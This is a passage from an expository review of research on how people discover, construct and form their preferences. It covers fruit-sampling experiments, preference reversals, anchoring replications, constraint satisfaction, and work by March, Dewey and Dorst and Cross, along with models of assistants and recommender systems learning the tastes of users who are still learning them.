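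Delaney and colleagues varied the game between participants. It lasted 10 or 20 rounds, the budget was enough for 3 or 6 units a round, and the starting guesses could be wrong by up to 25 or up to 49 points.

| | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 347 | 299 |
| Tried every fruit | 15.9% | 50.2% |
| Tried every fruit that was better than bread | 25.9% | 57.9% |
| Average error in beliefs at the end, in points | −2.9 | −2.0 |
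| Points earned in the last round, as a share of the maximum | 90.7% | 95.4% |

Participants with the larger budget were more likely to try every fruit (36%, against 27%). This fits the theory, because someone who buys six units a round gains more from finding a good fruit, while tasting it still takes only one unit. Noisier guesses made people more willing to try fruits that looked bad and less willing to try those that looked good. Contrary to the theory, people with 20 rounds ahead of them tried fewer goods in the first round than people with 10, even though they had more to gain from early trials. Delaney and colleagues have no explanation for this.

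Participants sometimes reversed their choices, buying more of one fruit than another and later doing the opposite. Delaney and colleagues report that reversals happened mainly in early rounds, but the evidence is mixed. There was no clear trend across all rounds, perhaps because participants had to make a few choices before they could contradict one. From the sixth round on, the chance of a reversal fell by about 0.6 percentage points a round. Learning could explain this decline, but participants could also have been choosing more carefully. In 21% of their choices, they took a good they knew to be worse than another on offer, and these errors also became rarer.

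Sampling also slowed. By round 20, participants had tried about 87% of the goods on average, and three-quarters of those in the longer game tried nothing new in the last five rounds. Delaney and colleagues infer that some goods would stay untried even in an endless game. The slowdown is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because participants also had less reason to explore as the game neared its end. Participants' beliefs are better evidence. In both versions, about a third ended up expecting no untried fruit to be better than bread, although at least one was. If they judged fruits only by expected value, they would have had no reason to try the untried ones, however long the game went on. About one in eight would have had no reason to do so even if they were willing to give up some expected value for information.

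The losses shrank but levelled off above zero. How much of the remaining 4.6% loss in the longer game came from undiscovered tastes is unclear. The time limit may explain some of it, since participants who ran out of time earned nothing, and about 6% of all rounds earned nothing. The values also varied so little that someone who bought only bread would have earned just under 90% of the maximum on average, so even a participant who learned nothing would have looked fairly efficient.

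### Why untried things look worse than they are

Suppose two fruits are both worth 70. A participant guesses 80 for the first and 60 for the second, so her average error is zero. She tries the first because it looks better than bread, and learns that it is worth 70. She never tries the second because it looks worse than bread, so her guess for it stays at 60. Her average error is now −5 because she has corrected only her overestimate.

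The same thing happened in the experiment. Participants' guesses were accurate on average at the start, but by round 20 they underestimated the fruits they had not yet tried by about 15 points.

From then on, this participant will consistently take the first fruit when it is there and bread when it is not, and she will never take the second fruit. Her choices fit a single ranking, so she would pass the tests of revealed preference, but the ranking puts bread above a fruit she would like more. Stable choices therefore do not show that a person knows her preferences, since she may have stopped experimenting. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, warn that undiscovered preferences could confuse the interpretation of all kinds of choice data. For example, an economist might conclude from the flat-hunter's twenty years of central flats that the flat-hunter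 dislikes quiet, but those choices may reflect only an untested guess.

None of this shows that real tastes exist before people try things, because the experimenters assigned the values. The game tests how people sample goods whose values are fixed. Its design rules out the possibility that choosing something changes how much a person likes it. It also lists every good from the start, so nobody could come to care about an attribute they had not thought of. The software displayed each good's value after a single purchase, whereas a first taste of coffee is a poor guide to how much someone will like it in a year.

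Evidence about real tastes is more indirect. Delaney and colleagues cite work by Kahneman and Jackie Snell suggesting that people predict their enjoyment fairly well when an experience is familiar and immediate. They also cite work by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler in which people failed to predict changes in their own tastes. If people often mispredict what they will enjoy, they must learn something by trying things. But they would be just as surprised if exposure had changed their taste as if it had revealed one they already had.

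### Helping someone who is still learning

The acceptance formula in the earlier sections assumes that a person knows her weights but sometimes makes mistakes when answering. If she is still learning her weights, her early answers contain a different kind of mistake, which depends on what she happens to have tried and can be self-perpetuating.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study the problem with a version of a standard puzzle about slot machines with unknown payouts. The setup resembles an assistant ordering someone's lunch. Each day she names a dish, the assistant orders that dish or a different one, and she finds out how good it is by eating it. The assistant sees only what she asks for and never learns how much she enjoyed the meal.

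If a diner already knows her tastes and occasionally misspeaks, an assistant that orders for her can choose whatever she has requested most often. It will make only a limited number of mistakes, however long it orders for her. Chan and colleagues prove that the same policy can fail permanently if she is still learning what she likes. Suppose that a new dish is better on average but disappoints her the first time. She goes back to asking for her usual dish, the assistant keeps ordering it, and neither of them finds out that the new dish is better. Even if she asked for the new dish again out of curiosity, the assistant would treat the request as a slip and overrule it.

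Chan and colleagues then simulated people choosing among four options over 50 rounds, where each round gave a reward of 1 or 0. They compared assistants trained on the person's actual way of learning with assistants trained on someone who knows her tastes but sometimes makes mistakes.

| How the simulated person chooses | Change in total reward if the assistant models her learning | Change if it assumes she knows her tastes |
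|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might plausibly be best | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to the best possible strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, an assistant that treated a learner as merely careless was worse than no assistant. After only five choices, its estimate of the learner's tastes could also be worse than before it had seen any choices.

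The person in the second row learns badly on her own, because one disappointment makes her abandon even the best option. With help, she does almost as well as the best unassisted strategy, because her next request always shows whether she liked the last dish, and the assistant can use this to learn what she likes. So people who are good at finding what they like are not always the easiest to help.

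Chan and colleagues let the assistant decide each time whether to act or leave the choice to the person. It settled into giving her a bit of everything first, then watching what she chose, and finally ordering what seemed to be her favourite. However, an assistant with the wrong theory of how she learns can do harm. The simulated person in the first row gained only from the assistant that modelled her correctly, and nobody knows exactly how real people learn their tastes.

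Two papers from the University of Virginia examine how much harder the modeller's task is when users are still learning their preferences. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021), the user learns only from recommendations she accepts, and rejects one only when she is confident that something else is better. She may therefore accept an option out of curiosity, so her rejections give the system more information than her acceptances. The system does best if it lets her build up experience before it starts dropping the options she rejects.

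This patience can require many recommendations. If the system is allowed to pick the wrong favourite with probability δ, the number it needs can grow in proportion to 1/δ. If it could see how much the user enjoyed each item, the number would grow only with log(1/δ). Cutting the chance of a mistake from 10% to 0.1% multiplies 1/δ by 100 but log(1/δ) by only 3.

In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022), the user chooses between two items at a time and judges an item accurately only if she has tried similar ones. If she wrongly rejects the best item, she learns nothing about it and will probably reject it again. The system narrows down her weights much like the method that treats each answer as final, but it first has to determine whether her answers are reliable enough to rule any weights out. Yao and colleagues prove that the system's total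 loss over T rounds grows roughly as T^(1/2 + γ), where γ is larger if she learns more slowly. Leaving constants aside, the loss over 10,000 rounds is about 100 when γ is close to 0 and 1,000 when it is 1/4. As γ approaches 1/2, she stops learning her own tastes and the system's average loss per round stops falling. Yao and colleagues tested this method only on artificial data.

### Whether markets teach people what they want

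If inconsistent choices are errors of inexperience, as Plott's hypothesis holds, they should fade as people repeat a decision with real money at stake. This prediction about real behaviour does not depend on assigned values. A common test uses preference reversals, in which people typically choose a gamble with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second.

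Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2006), in *Market Experience Eliminates Some Anomalies*, ran two experiments to test whether repeated markets would eliminate preference reversals, in which people choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the long shot. A moderate amount of experience did remove this pattern, but more experience produced the opposite one, in which people chose the long shot and put a higher price on the safer gamble. Participants tended to lower their bids after a bad result, which could explain both findings. A long shot usually pays nothing, so repeated disappointment would push its price down to a level consistent with people's choices and then below it. If so, the consistency was temporary, and someone who stopped the experiment at that point would have counted the result as support for Plott's view that people discover their preferences through experience.

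Other results are also mixed. In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007), repeated markets narrowed the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to sell it, but did not reduce preference reversals. In *Repeated Rounds with Price Feedback in Experimental Auction Valuation* (Corrigan, Drichoutis and colleagues, 2011), people who saw the market price after each round of an auction for lotteries were more likely to reverse their preferences than people who did not. People do learn quickly when an experimenter takes them through a cycle of trades that loses them money, and they apply the lesson to new gambles. Loomes and colleagues reply that shoppers rarely face such trades except in confidence tricks.

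People learn less in ordinary markets because only some of their mistakes lose them money. Suppose a mug is worth £6 to someone who bids £9 for it. If the price is £8, she buys at a loss and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £10, she doesn't buy the mug and has no such reason, although she has overbid by just as much. Her mistake persists, like the pessimistic guesses about fruit, because she never tests it. Loomes and colleagues conclude that market experience should correct the bids that set the price, but not necessarily any others. They therefore looked for preference reversals in market prices as well as in individual bids, and the reversals faded in neither.

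These results count against the claim that markets in general bring out consistent preferences. They are weaker evidence on whether people discover their tastes by consuming things. As Loomes and colleagues point out, repeating a market is different from repeating the consumption, and playing a gamble shows a person whether she won, which tells her little about how much risk she likes. A more direct test would be to follow people as they repeatedly ate unfamiliar foods or lived in unfamiliar flats, and check whether those with different first impressions ended with the same ranking.

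Kahneman later took a position between accepting Plott's view and rejecting it outright, in emails that Sugden published. He thought that people can sometimes tell which of their conflicting answers is truer to them. In one example, someone arrives at a theatre having lost either her ticket or the same amount in cash, and has to decide whether to buy a ticket. People asked first about the lost ticket often said no, then yes when asked about the cash, while people asked in the opposite order said yes both times. Kahneman took this to mean that they trusted the answer about cash more, though he described the study as informal. He had also asked people to choose between public health programmes, describing the same programmes once by lives saved and once by lives lost. When he showed them that their answers conflicted, they were dumbfounded, and neither answer seemed to them more truly their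 own.

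## The case that preferences are constructed in the act of choosing

Kahneman's participants were dumbfounded when he showed them that their answers about public health programmes conflicted. On the construction view, they had no settled preference and worked out each answer from the description they were given. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, quotes a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls the pitches as he sees them, and the second calls them as they are. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them", which matches the construction view that preferences are formed in the act of choosing.

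Slovic applies the third umpire's view mainly to choices among important, complex or unfamiliar options, such as jobs, surgical treatments and homes. People facing such choices decide in whatever way suits the task, rather than reading their preferences off a "master list". John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson call them adaptive decision makers. The flat-hunter might consider only the attribute that matters most to her, ignore whatever the flats have in common, or start from the asking rent and adjust. If two flats seem about equally good, she might bring in a new consideration, such as the walk to her sister's, to decide between them. Her method depends on how hard the choice is, how much time she has and how the agent puts the question, so her preference may depend on these things too.

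### A bet that people choose but price lower

Suppose someone can choose between an 8-in-9 chance of winning $4 and a 1-in-9 chance of winning $40. Many people choose the first bet but set a higher selling price on the second. For example, a woman might choose the first bet even though she would sell it for $3.50 and the second for $5.

Her choice and her prices are each reasonable on their own, since the long shot pays more on average ($4.44 against $3.56) but usually pays nothing. But they conflict. If her prices are right, she likes the long shot as much as $5 and the safer bet as much as $3.50. She prefers $5 to $3.50, so she should prefer the long shot, yet she chose the safer bet.

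Theories of rational choice assume procedure invariance, meaning that equivalent ways of eliciting a preference should produce the same ranking. But choosing and pricing produce opposite rankings here. Either her preferences are circular, or at least one of the two methods does not measure a ranking she already had.

This can cost her money. If she trades at her own prices, a dealer can sell her the long shot for $5, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $3.50. She then has no bet and is $1.50 poorer. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, first demonstrated such reversals, and some of their participants kept to the pattern even when they lost money this way.

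They later repeated the experiment on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. In a typical pair, the safer bet had an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The long shot had a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both gained nine chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. But 88% asked a higher price for the long shot, including 87% of those who had just chosen the safer bet. Knowing which bet a gambler chose was therefore almost no help in predicting which one she would price higher. Random error around a fixed ranking doesn't explain this well, because it should have split the prices about as evenly as the choices.

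In 1979, well before Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, he and his colleague David Grether set out to discredit the finding of preference reversals as it applied to economics. They addressed thirteen possible objections, including the suspicion that people behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. The reversals persisted, and other economists found that higher stakes did not remove them. The reversals did disappear in some markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but not in the markets that Loomes and colleagues ran.

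### Why choosing and pricing disagree

Slovic describes how Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) separated circular preferences from faulty prices. They had people choose between each bet and a sum of cash that fell between the two prices, such as $4 in the example above. Someone whose prices are accurate will take the long shot over $4, and $4 over the safer bet. Since she also takes the safer bet over the long shot, her preferences are circular. If she instead takes $4 over the long shot, she overpriced it when she said it was worth $5. Only 10% of the reversals were circular, while overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds.

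Slovic's explanation is that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. A price is in dollars, so people setting one give more weight to the dollars they could win. The additive formula can roughly show this effect if each bet is scored from 0 to 1 on its chance of winning and on its prize. The safer bet scores 0.89 for its chance and 0.10 for its prize, while the long shot scores 0.11 and 1.

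| Weight on chance | Safer bet | Long shot | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, when choosing | 0.57 | 0.47 | Safer bet |
| 0.4, when pricing | 0.42 | 0.64 | Long shot |
| 0.5, the average of the two | 0.49 | 0.56 | Long shot |

A modeller who pooled her choices and prices might settle on a weight of 0.5, and would then predict the wrong choice.

Several experiments support this explanation. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two instead of money. Reversals also occurred without gambling. People chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years 74% of the time, but put a higher cash price on the later payment 75% of the time. In another study, people whose answers reversed had spent more of their time looking at the payoffs when pricing than when choosing. The eye-tracking study *Attentional shifts and preference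 reversals* also reports direct evidence that attention plays a part.

Choosing also biases people towards the attribute they consider most important, perhaps because it gives them a good reason for their choice. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. The flat-hunter might put more weight on sleep when choosing between two flats than when naming the highest rent she would pay for each.

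The prices people name can still be steadier than their choices. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* argues that naming a price makes people think of outside standards, such as what similar goods cost. So the highest rent the flat-hunter names might stay the same from week to week because she knows the local market, even if she doesn't know what quiet is worth to her.

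### Prices that start from a random number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested whether an irrelevant number could change what people would pay. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Across the six products, students with above-median numbers offered 57% to 107% more than the others. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

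Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices rather than a single price. Suppose a shopper would pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If someone asks whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, she might say yes or no. Once she says yes, she treats the answer as a precedent and concludes that the rare bottle must be worth more than $25 to her. Her later prices are orderly, but they depend on a first answer that was partly arbitrary. If she remembers her past choices and keeps new ones consistent with them, she can pass every test of revealed preference without having had a ranking before she chose.

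The students might have known too little about keyboards and wine, so the next experiment used something people could sample in full, a 30-second high-pitched scream played over headphones. Some of the 132 participants had to say whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, others whether they would for 50 cents, and the rest were not asked. Then, over nine rounds, everyone stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds.

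Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated this experiment as closely as they could with 116 students in Bologna. The table gives the average payment people asked for, in US cents for the original and euro cents for the replication.

| First question | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| "For 10 cents?" | 39.8 | 19.6 |
| None | 43.9 | 22.8 |
| "For 50 cents?" | 59.6 | 25.2 |

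The higher number raised the payments people asked for by 50% in the original study and by 29% in the replication, where the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.25). The smaller effect also depended on counting every answer above 100 cents as 101, as Ariely and colleagues had done. Without this adjustment, the two groups asked for almost exactly the same amount.

Many readers took this as a failure to replicate. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, objected that the results were entirely consistent with the original. The statistics mostly support their objection. Relative to the spread of people's answers, the effect was 0.26 in the replication (confidence interval −0.19 to 0.71). Maniadis and colleagues put the original effect at about 0.94 (0.50 to 1.38), so the intervals overlap. With only 76 people in the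 groups that saw a number, the replication had roughly an even chance of detecting an effect half the size of the original. Maniadis and colleagues themselves warn against relying on one small experiment.

Later work suggests that the anchoring effect is real in some settings but usually smaller than the first results implied. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept, after strong early results had been followed by weaker and less consistent ones. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) notes that irrelevant numbers reliably influence judgements of fact, but that results for preferences have been inconsistent. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, quoted in Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects*, found very weak effects for common goods and none for lotteries. It may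 also matter whether people have to think about the number. A 2020 study, listed in FORRT's atlas of replications under *Seemingly incidental anchoring*, found no detectable effect from prices that people merely happened to see, but did find one from numbers they had to consider explicitly.

The threefold difference in keyboard prices is therefore a poor guide to how arbitrary people's valuations usually are. The construction view does not depend on that result, because it is also supported by preference reversals, which have persisted despite far more attempts to eliminate them.

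### The order in which reasons come to mind

Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory to explain how people work out a value when they need one. On their account, people ask themselves a series of questions, one at a time, such as "why would I want this?" and "why wouldn't I?". The first question brings more reasons to mind than the second, partly because attention runs out and partly because the first set of reasons makes the others harder to recall.

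Suppose the flat-hunter can think of five reasons in answer to her first question and three in answer to her second. If she first asks why she should rent the courtyard flat, she has five reasons for and three against. If she first asks why she should not, the numbers are reversed, even though she knows the same facts about the flat.

Johnson and colleagues used the theory to explain why people usually ask more to sell a thing than they would pay to buy it. They had buyers and sellers list their thoughts, then scored the order from −1 (every reason to value the thing less came first) to 1 (every reason to value it more came first). Both groups tended to list the favourable reasons first, but sellers did so more, scoring 0.62 to the buyers' 0.26. The lists alone cannot show that order affects price, because people who value something highly may simply think of its good points first. The better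 evidence is that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices shrank or disappeared when the researchers told people to consider the reasons in the opposite order.

### Weights that shift towards the emerging choice

According to another theory, constraint satisfaction, a person's weights and her choice influence each other. As her weights make her lean towards one option, she puts more weight on its strengths and less on its weaknesses. This makes her lean further, until one option is clearly ahead.

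A simple rule shows how this can turn a narrow lead into a wide one. The bus-stop flat scores 0.9 for cheapness and 0.2 for quiet, and the courtyard flat scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the flat-hunter's weight on quiet is 0.45, the courtyard flat leads by 0.05. Under the rule, each round of thought raises that weight by half the courtyard flat's lead, so after four rounds the weight is about 0.65 and the lead is about 0.25. If the weight had started at 0.35, the bus-stop flat would have led by 0.05, and four rounds would have cut the weight on quiet to about 0.15. In both cases, the starting weight determines which flat leads, and deliberation widens the lead from 0.05 to about 0.25.

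In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Dan Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues tested whether such shifts last. They had 28 students rate features of jobs, such as a cubicle or a long commute, and say how much weight each type of feature deserved. The students then chose between two imaginary jobs, one with a short commute and a private office, the other with better pay and more holiday. They repeated the ratings and weights straight after choosing and again a week later.

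Before choosing, students gave an average weight of 5.7 out of 8 both to the features on which the job they later chose was stronger and to those on which it was weaker. Straight after the choice, the weights were 5.9 and 4.6. A week later they were 5.2 and 4.8, so about 70% of the gap had closed. Ratings of the features also shifted towards the chosen job and were back near their original level after a week.

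In a second experiment, 82 students made two such choices and repeated their ratings about 10 to 15 minutes later. In three of the four groups, divided by the job they chose, the ratings had returned to their starting level. The exception was the group that chose the job with better pay, a cubicle and a long commute. Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. They point out that the shifts had disappeared within a week in the first experiment, but only about 16 people chose that job there, compared with about 52 in the second.

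The shifts strengthened students' existing leanings and did not reverse them. This fits a moderate version of the construction view, in which people have rough preferences beforehand and sharpen them to make a decision. Part of the shift may also come from the wording, because the questions straight after the choice named the employer. A student who rated the cubicle "at Bonnie's Best" might have had that company's higher salary in mind.

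If the pattern holds for real decisions, the flat-hunter will sign her lease when the courtyard flat looks better to her than it did before or will a week later. Simon and colleagues suggest that this could explain some regret after purchases. It could also lead a modeller who measured her weight on quiet on the day she signed to overestimate it. But the students had no reason to think about the jobs again, because the researchers told them that both employers had moved away, whereas a tenant lives in the flat she chose and may go over the decision many times. Other earlier studies found that such shifts occur mostly before people commit themselves, which distinguishes them from the effects that free-choice experiments are designed to detect, which come from having chosen.

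### How repeated choices settle a preference

People who have bought several prams seem to know what they want in one. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) proposes that people construct their preferences when they are new to a type of product and settle on more stable ones as they make choices.

They tested this with 84 students and a set of unpleasant noises that varied in loudness, length and how much the students earned for listening. One group began by reading descriptions of the noises, and another also heard them. A third made easy choices, in which one noise paid less but was otherwise identical. The last group made hard choices that required trading one attribute against another. Everyone then made 45 choices before rating all the noises.

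Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a choice contradicted the final ratings. The totals did not differ significantly between the groups, but three groups became steadily more consistent over the 45 choices. The students who had begun with hard choices showed no significant trend, possibly because they had already settled their preferences. They were also less sure of their preferences than the students who had begun with easy choices. Easy choices seem to have made people more confident without helping them work out which trade-offs they wanted to make.

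In a later study, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rated the ovens. Their choices contradicted their ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. Over time, they also chose faster and grew more confident about their weights. Someone choosing at random would contradict the ratings about 67% of the time, so the students began little better than chance and still contradicted themselves in about half of their later choices. Because the later choices were made closer in time to the ratings, they would have matched the ratings better even if the students' preferences had kept drifting at the same rate.

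These results seem to conflict with those of Simon and colleagues, whose students soon went back to their earlier ratings, but the tasks were different. Most students already know how they feel about commutes and salaries, but few have been paid to hear noises. Simon and colleagues expect the effects to last longer when the attributes are new to people.

The discovery view also predicts consolidation, since someone learning a fixed taste should become more consistent. The views differ on whether a person's starting point affects the preferences she ends up with. If two groups of beginners made the same number of hard choices in different orders and settled on different weights, that would favour construction. Hoeffler and Ariely did not test this. They do distinguish consolidation from acquiring a taste, as when beer drinkers start with light, sweet beers and come to prefer bitter ones. In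 that case, the preferred trade-off changes instead of becoming more definite.

### When the setting carries information

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, argue that constructed preferences can be rational, though psychologists often present them as evidence of irrationality. They say rational choice theory does not require a person to have a utility ready for every possible option. In their view, her rationality depends on whether she constructs the utility sensibly, and changing her mind with the context is often sensible because the context carries information.

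For example, people rate a medical treatment more highly if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die. The two statements are logically equivalent, but speakers are more likely to mention survival when a treatment saves more patients than the usual one. Listeners can therefore reasonably infer from the wording that the treatment is relatively good. In one study, the wording had less effect when researchers blocked this inference.

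Defaults can work in the same way. Many more people are registered as organ donors in countries with opt-out systems than in countries with opt-in systems. Participants who heard that policymakers had made donation the default were more likely to infer that the policymakers thought donation was a good idea. The inference was reasonable, since participants asked to set the policy themselves tended to choose the default that matched their own views.

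People can also learn about an option from the others on offer. Suppose an employer is considering a programmer who has written 70 programs in a language the employer doesn't know. That number means little until the employer compares it with another applicant's 10, which makes it look impressive. Seeing a second flat similarly helps the flat-hunter judge noise levels.

McKenzie and colleagues therefore propose judging a person's rationality by whether her preferences change as much as her beliefs justify, rather than by whether her preferences stay the same across contexts. This defence works well for wording, defaults and unfamiliar options, but much less well for the two bets. An 8-in-9 chance of $4 is fully described, and a request for its price adds no information about it. The last two digits of a social security number likewise give no information about a keyboard.

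A defender of the fixed view could also accept most of this argument. If the flat-hunter learns what counts as quiet by seeing a second flat, her beliefs about the flats change, but the weight she gives to quiet may stay the same. Context effects of this kind then show that people work out their valuations on the spot, but don't rule out stable weights.

### A utility model with moving weights

The updating method described earlier assumes that the flat-hunter has the same weights at every viewing. A modeller who doubts this can let the weights move by mixing the posterior with the original prior before each new answer:

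next prior(w) = (1 − m)·posterior(w) + m·original prior(w)

Here m is the chance that, since the last viewing, she has formed a new weight drawn at random from the original prior. After she rejected flat A and accepted flat B, the probabilities of a weight on quiet of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 were 0.684, 0.282 and 0.034. The original prior gave each a probability of 1/3. If m is 10%, the new probability of 0.2 is

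0.9·0.684 + 0.1·0.333 ≈ 0.649

The other two become 0.287 and 0.064. The modeller then updates on her next answer in the usual way.

Mixing makes old answers count for less. With m at 10%, there is a 48% chance that her weight has stayed the same over seven viewings. The order of the answers also matters. When the modeller also mixes between flats A and B, the final probability that her weight is 0.2 is 0.669 if she sees A first and 0.675 if she sees B first. The difference is small because there are only two answers.

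Mixing has a much larger effect when she changes her mind after a long search. Suppose she rejects ten flats like A and accepts ten like B, in alternation, but then starts to accept every flat like A. Without mixing, she would have to accept 39 of them before 0.8 became the most likely weight. With 10% mixing, two are enough. However, mixing also prevents the modeller from ever being very sure. If she had kept giving the same answers, the probability that her weight is 0.2 would have levelled off at about 92%, whereas without mixing it would have approached 100%.

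The formula does not explain why a weight moves. It gives the same chance of a change whether the agent has asked her to choose a flat or name a rent, although preference reversals suggest that this matters. It also pulls the estimate back towards the modeller's original prior, whereas Simon's students returned to their own earlier ratings. Nor does it favour the flat she is leaning towards. A modeller could add these effects, for example by using separate weights for choices and prices, or by reducing m as she gains experience, to represent consolidation. Each addition needs more data to estimate and makes it easier to fit answers that were merely careless.

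Even a model that fits well cannot show that she is constructing her preferences, because her answers might look the same if she were discovering a fixed taste or if a new job had changed her taste. The agent could learn more by varying the form of its questions. Suppose she gives quiet less weight whenever the agent asks her to name a rent, and returns to her earlier weight whenever it asks her to choose. Discovery and a change of taste would both be poor explanations, because neither should depend on how the question is asked.

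## The case that goals emerge together with solutions

On the emergence view, someone looking for a flat may start without quiet as a standard and pick it up from the flats she sees. This differs from giving quiet more weight on some days than on others, which requires her to have already thought of it.

### Acting to find out what one wants

The organisation theorist James March thought that people often act before they know what they want, and that this can be sensible. *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (March, 1978) describes rational choice as involving two guesses, one about what will happen and one about what the person will want when it does. Research on bounded rationality had already changed how theorists treated the first guess, and March wanted them to examine the second as closely. If the flat-hunter signs a two-year lease above a bar, she has to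 guess whether the bar will stay open and whether she will mind it.

March argued that people are not only uncertain about their future tastes but also choose some actions partly to develop preferences they do not have yet, and sometimes keep their aims vague on purpose. He also questioned what he called the preexistence of purpose. *The Technology of Foolishness*, an NYU Stern class handout on his ideas, defines this as the belief that we begin with goals, choose on the basis of them, and can explain our actions only in terms of them. March suggested treating a goal as a hypothesis instead. Someone who suspects she would like having noisy, friendly neighbours could live for a while as if she did, and see whether she likes it. He did not recommend this for every decision. *March and the pursuit of organizational intelligence* (2020) concludes from his work as a whole that organisations need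 both orderly procedure and "sensible foolishness".

Herbert Simon made a similar argument in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, where he discussed designing without final goals. His example was oil painting. Each patch of paint changes the pattern on the canvas, which gives the painter ideas for the next patch. Simon thought city planners were in much the same position. They cannot foresee what later generations will want, so their real product is the starting point for the next round of planning.

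Simon is better known for aspiration levels, which rise and fall with what a searcher finds. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) cites these levels as evidence that standards emerge, but they support only a weak version of that idea. If the flat-hunter's acceptance level rises from 5 to 7, she wants more of the same thing, and a modeller can represent the change by letting τ vary. Simon's painter, however, ends up with a goal that was not on the list before.

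The philosopher John Dewey thought that goals in general form this way. According to the summary in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), he held that people do not choose goals in advance, but form provisional "ends-in-view" as they act and adjust them in response to the results. Dewey also denied that anyone can judge an end apart from the means to it. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he used Charles Lamb's comic story of villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and who then burn down a house whenever they want more. Dewey argued that their behaviour would not be absurd if the value of an end did not depend on the means. An economist can accept the story without accepting Dewey's conclusion, because villagers with a fixed utility function that includes both pork and houses would also stop burning houses. But his claim that people revise the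 ends themselves as they act conflicts with the view that preferences are fixed.

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who work to value something they cannot yet fully appreciate. One example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she hopes to love classical music, but who may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. Stigler and Becker would say that she lacks only skill, but on Callard's account she also does not yet value the music, or has only begun to. She cannot yet say why she should listen to it, though she can tell that chocolate is the wrong reason.

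The student resembles the tenant who rents a quiet flat for a month to see whether she likes it. But if the student got bored, she would conclude that she had not learned to listen yet, whereas the tenant would decide that she doesn't like the flat. The student has a rough idea of the person she wants to become, which Simon's painter need not have.

### Nine designers and a litter bin

These writers chose their own examples, whereas Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, report an experiment. Nine industrial designers, each with at least five years' experience, had two and a half hours to design a litter system for a new Dutch train. They thought aloud throughout and could ask the experimenter for information sheets on topics such as materials, production techniques and passengers' views.

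In the 26th minute, one designer thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. He then realised that the train's toilets already provided a way to get rid of waste, and asked how they worked. He was shocked to hear that they emptied onto the track, and adopted the goal of changing that too. He began to design a container that would suck in litter and compress it. Five design teachers later gave his concept the highest score for creativity and the second-highest overall.

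Dorst and Cross concluded that creative designers develop the problem and the solution together, rather than settling the problem first. Designers notice some structure in the problem, use it to sketch part of a solution, and then restate the problem in light of the sketch. Following Mary Lou Maher and her colleagues, Dorst and Cross call this the co-evolution of problem and solution.

Designers sometimes changed the problem without changing what they cared about. Another designer decided after 20 minutes that a litter "system" must include a way of emptying the bins. He later went back to the existing method of emptying them, and then dropped an idea for building the bin into a seat because he was short of time. He expanded his task and then narrowed it, but he may have valued the same things throughout.

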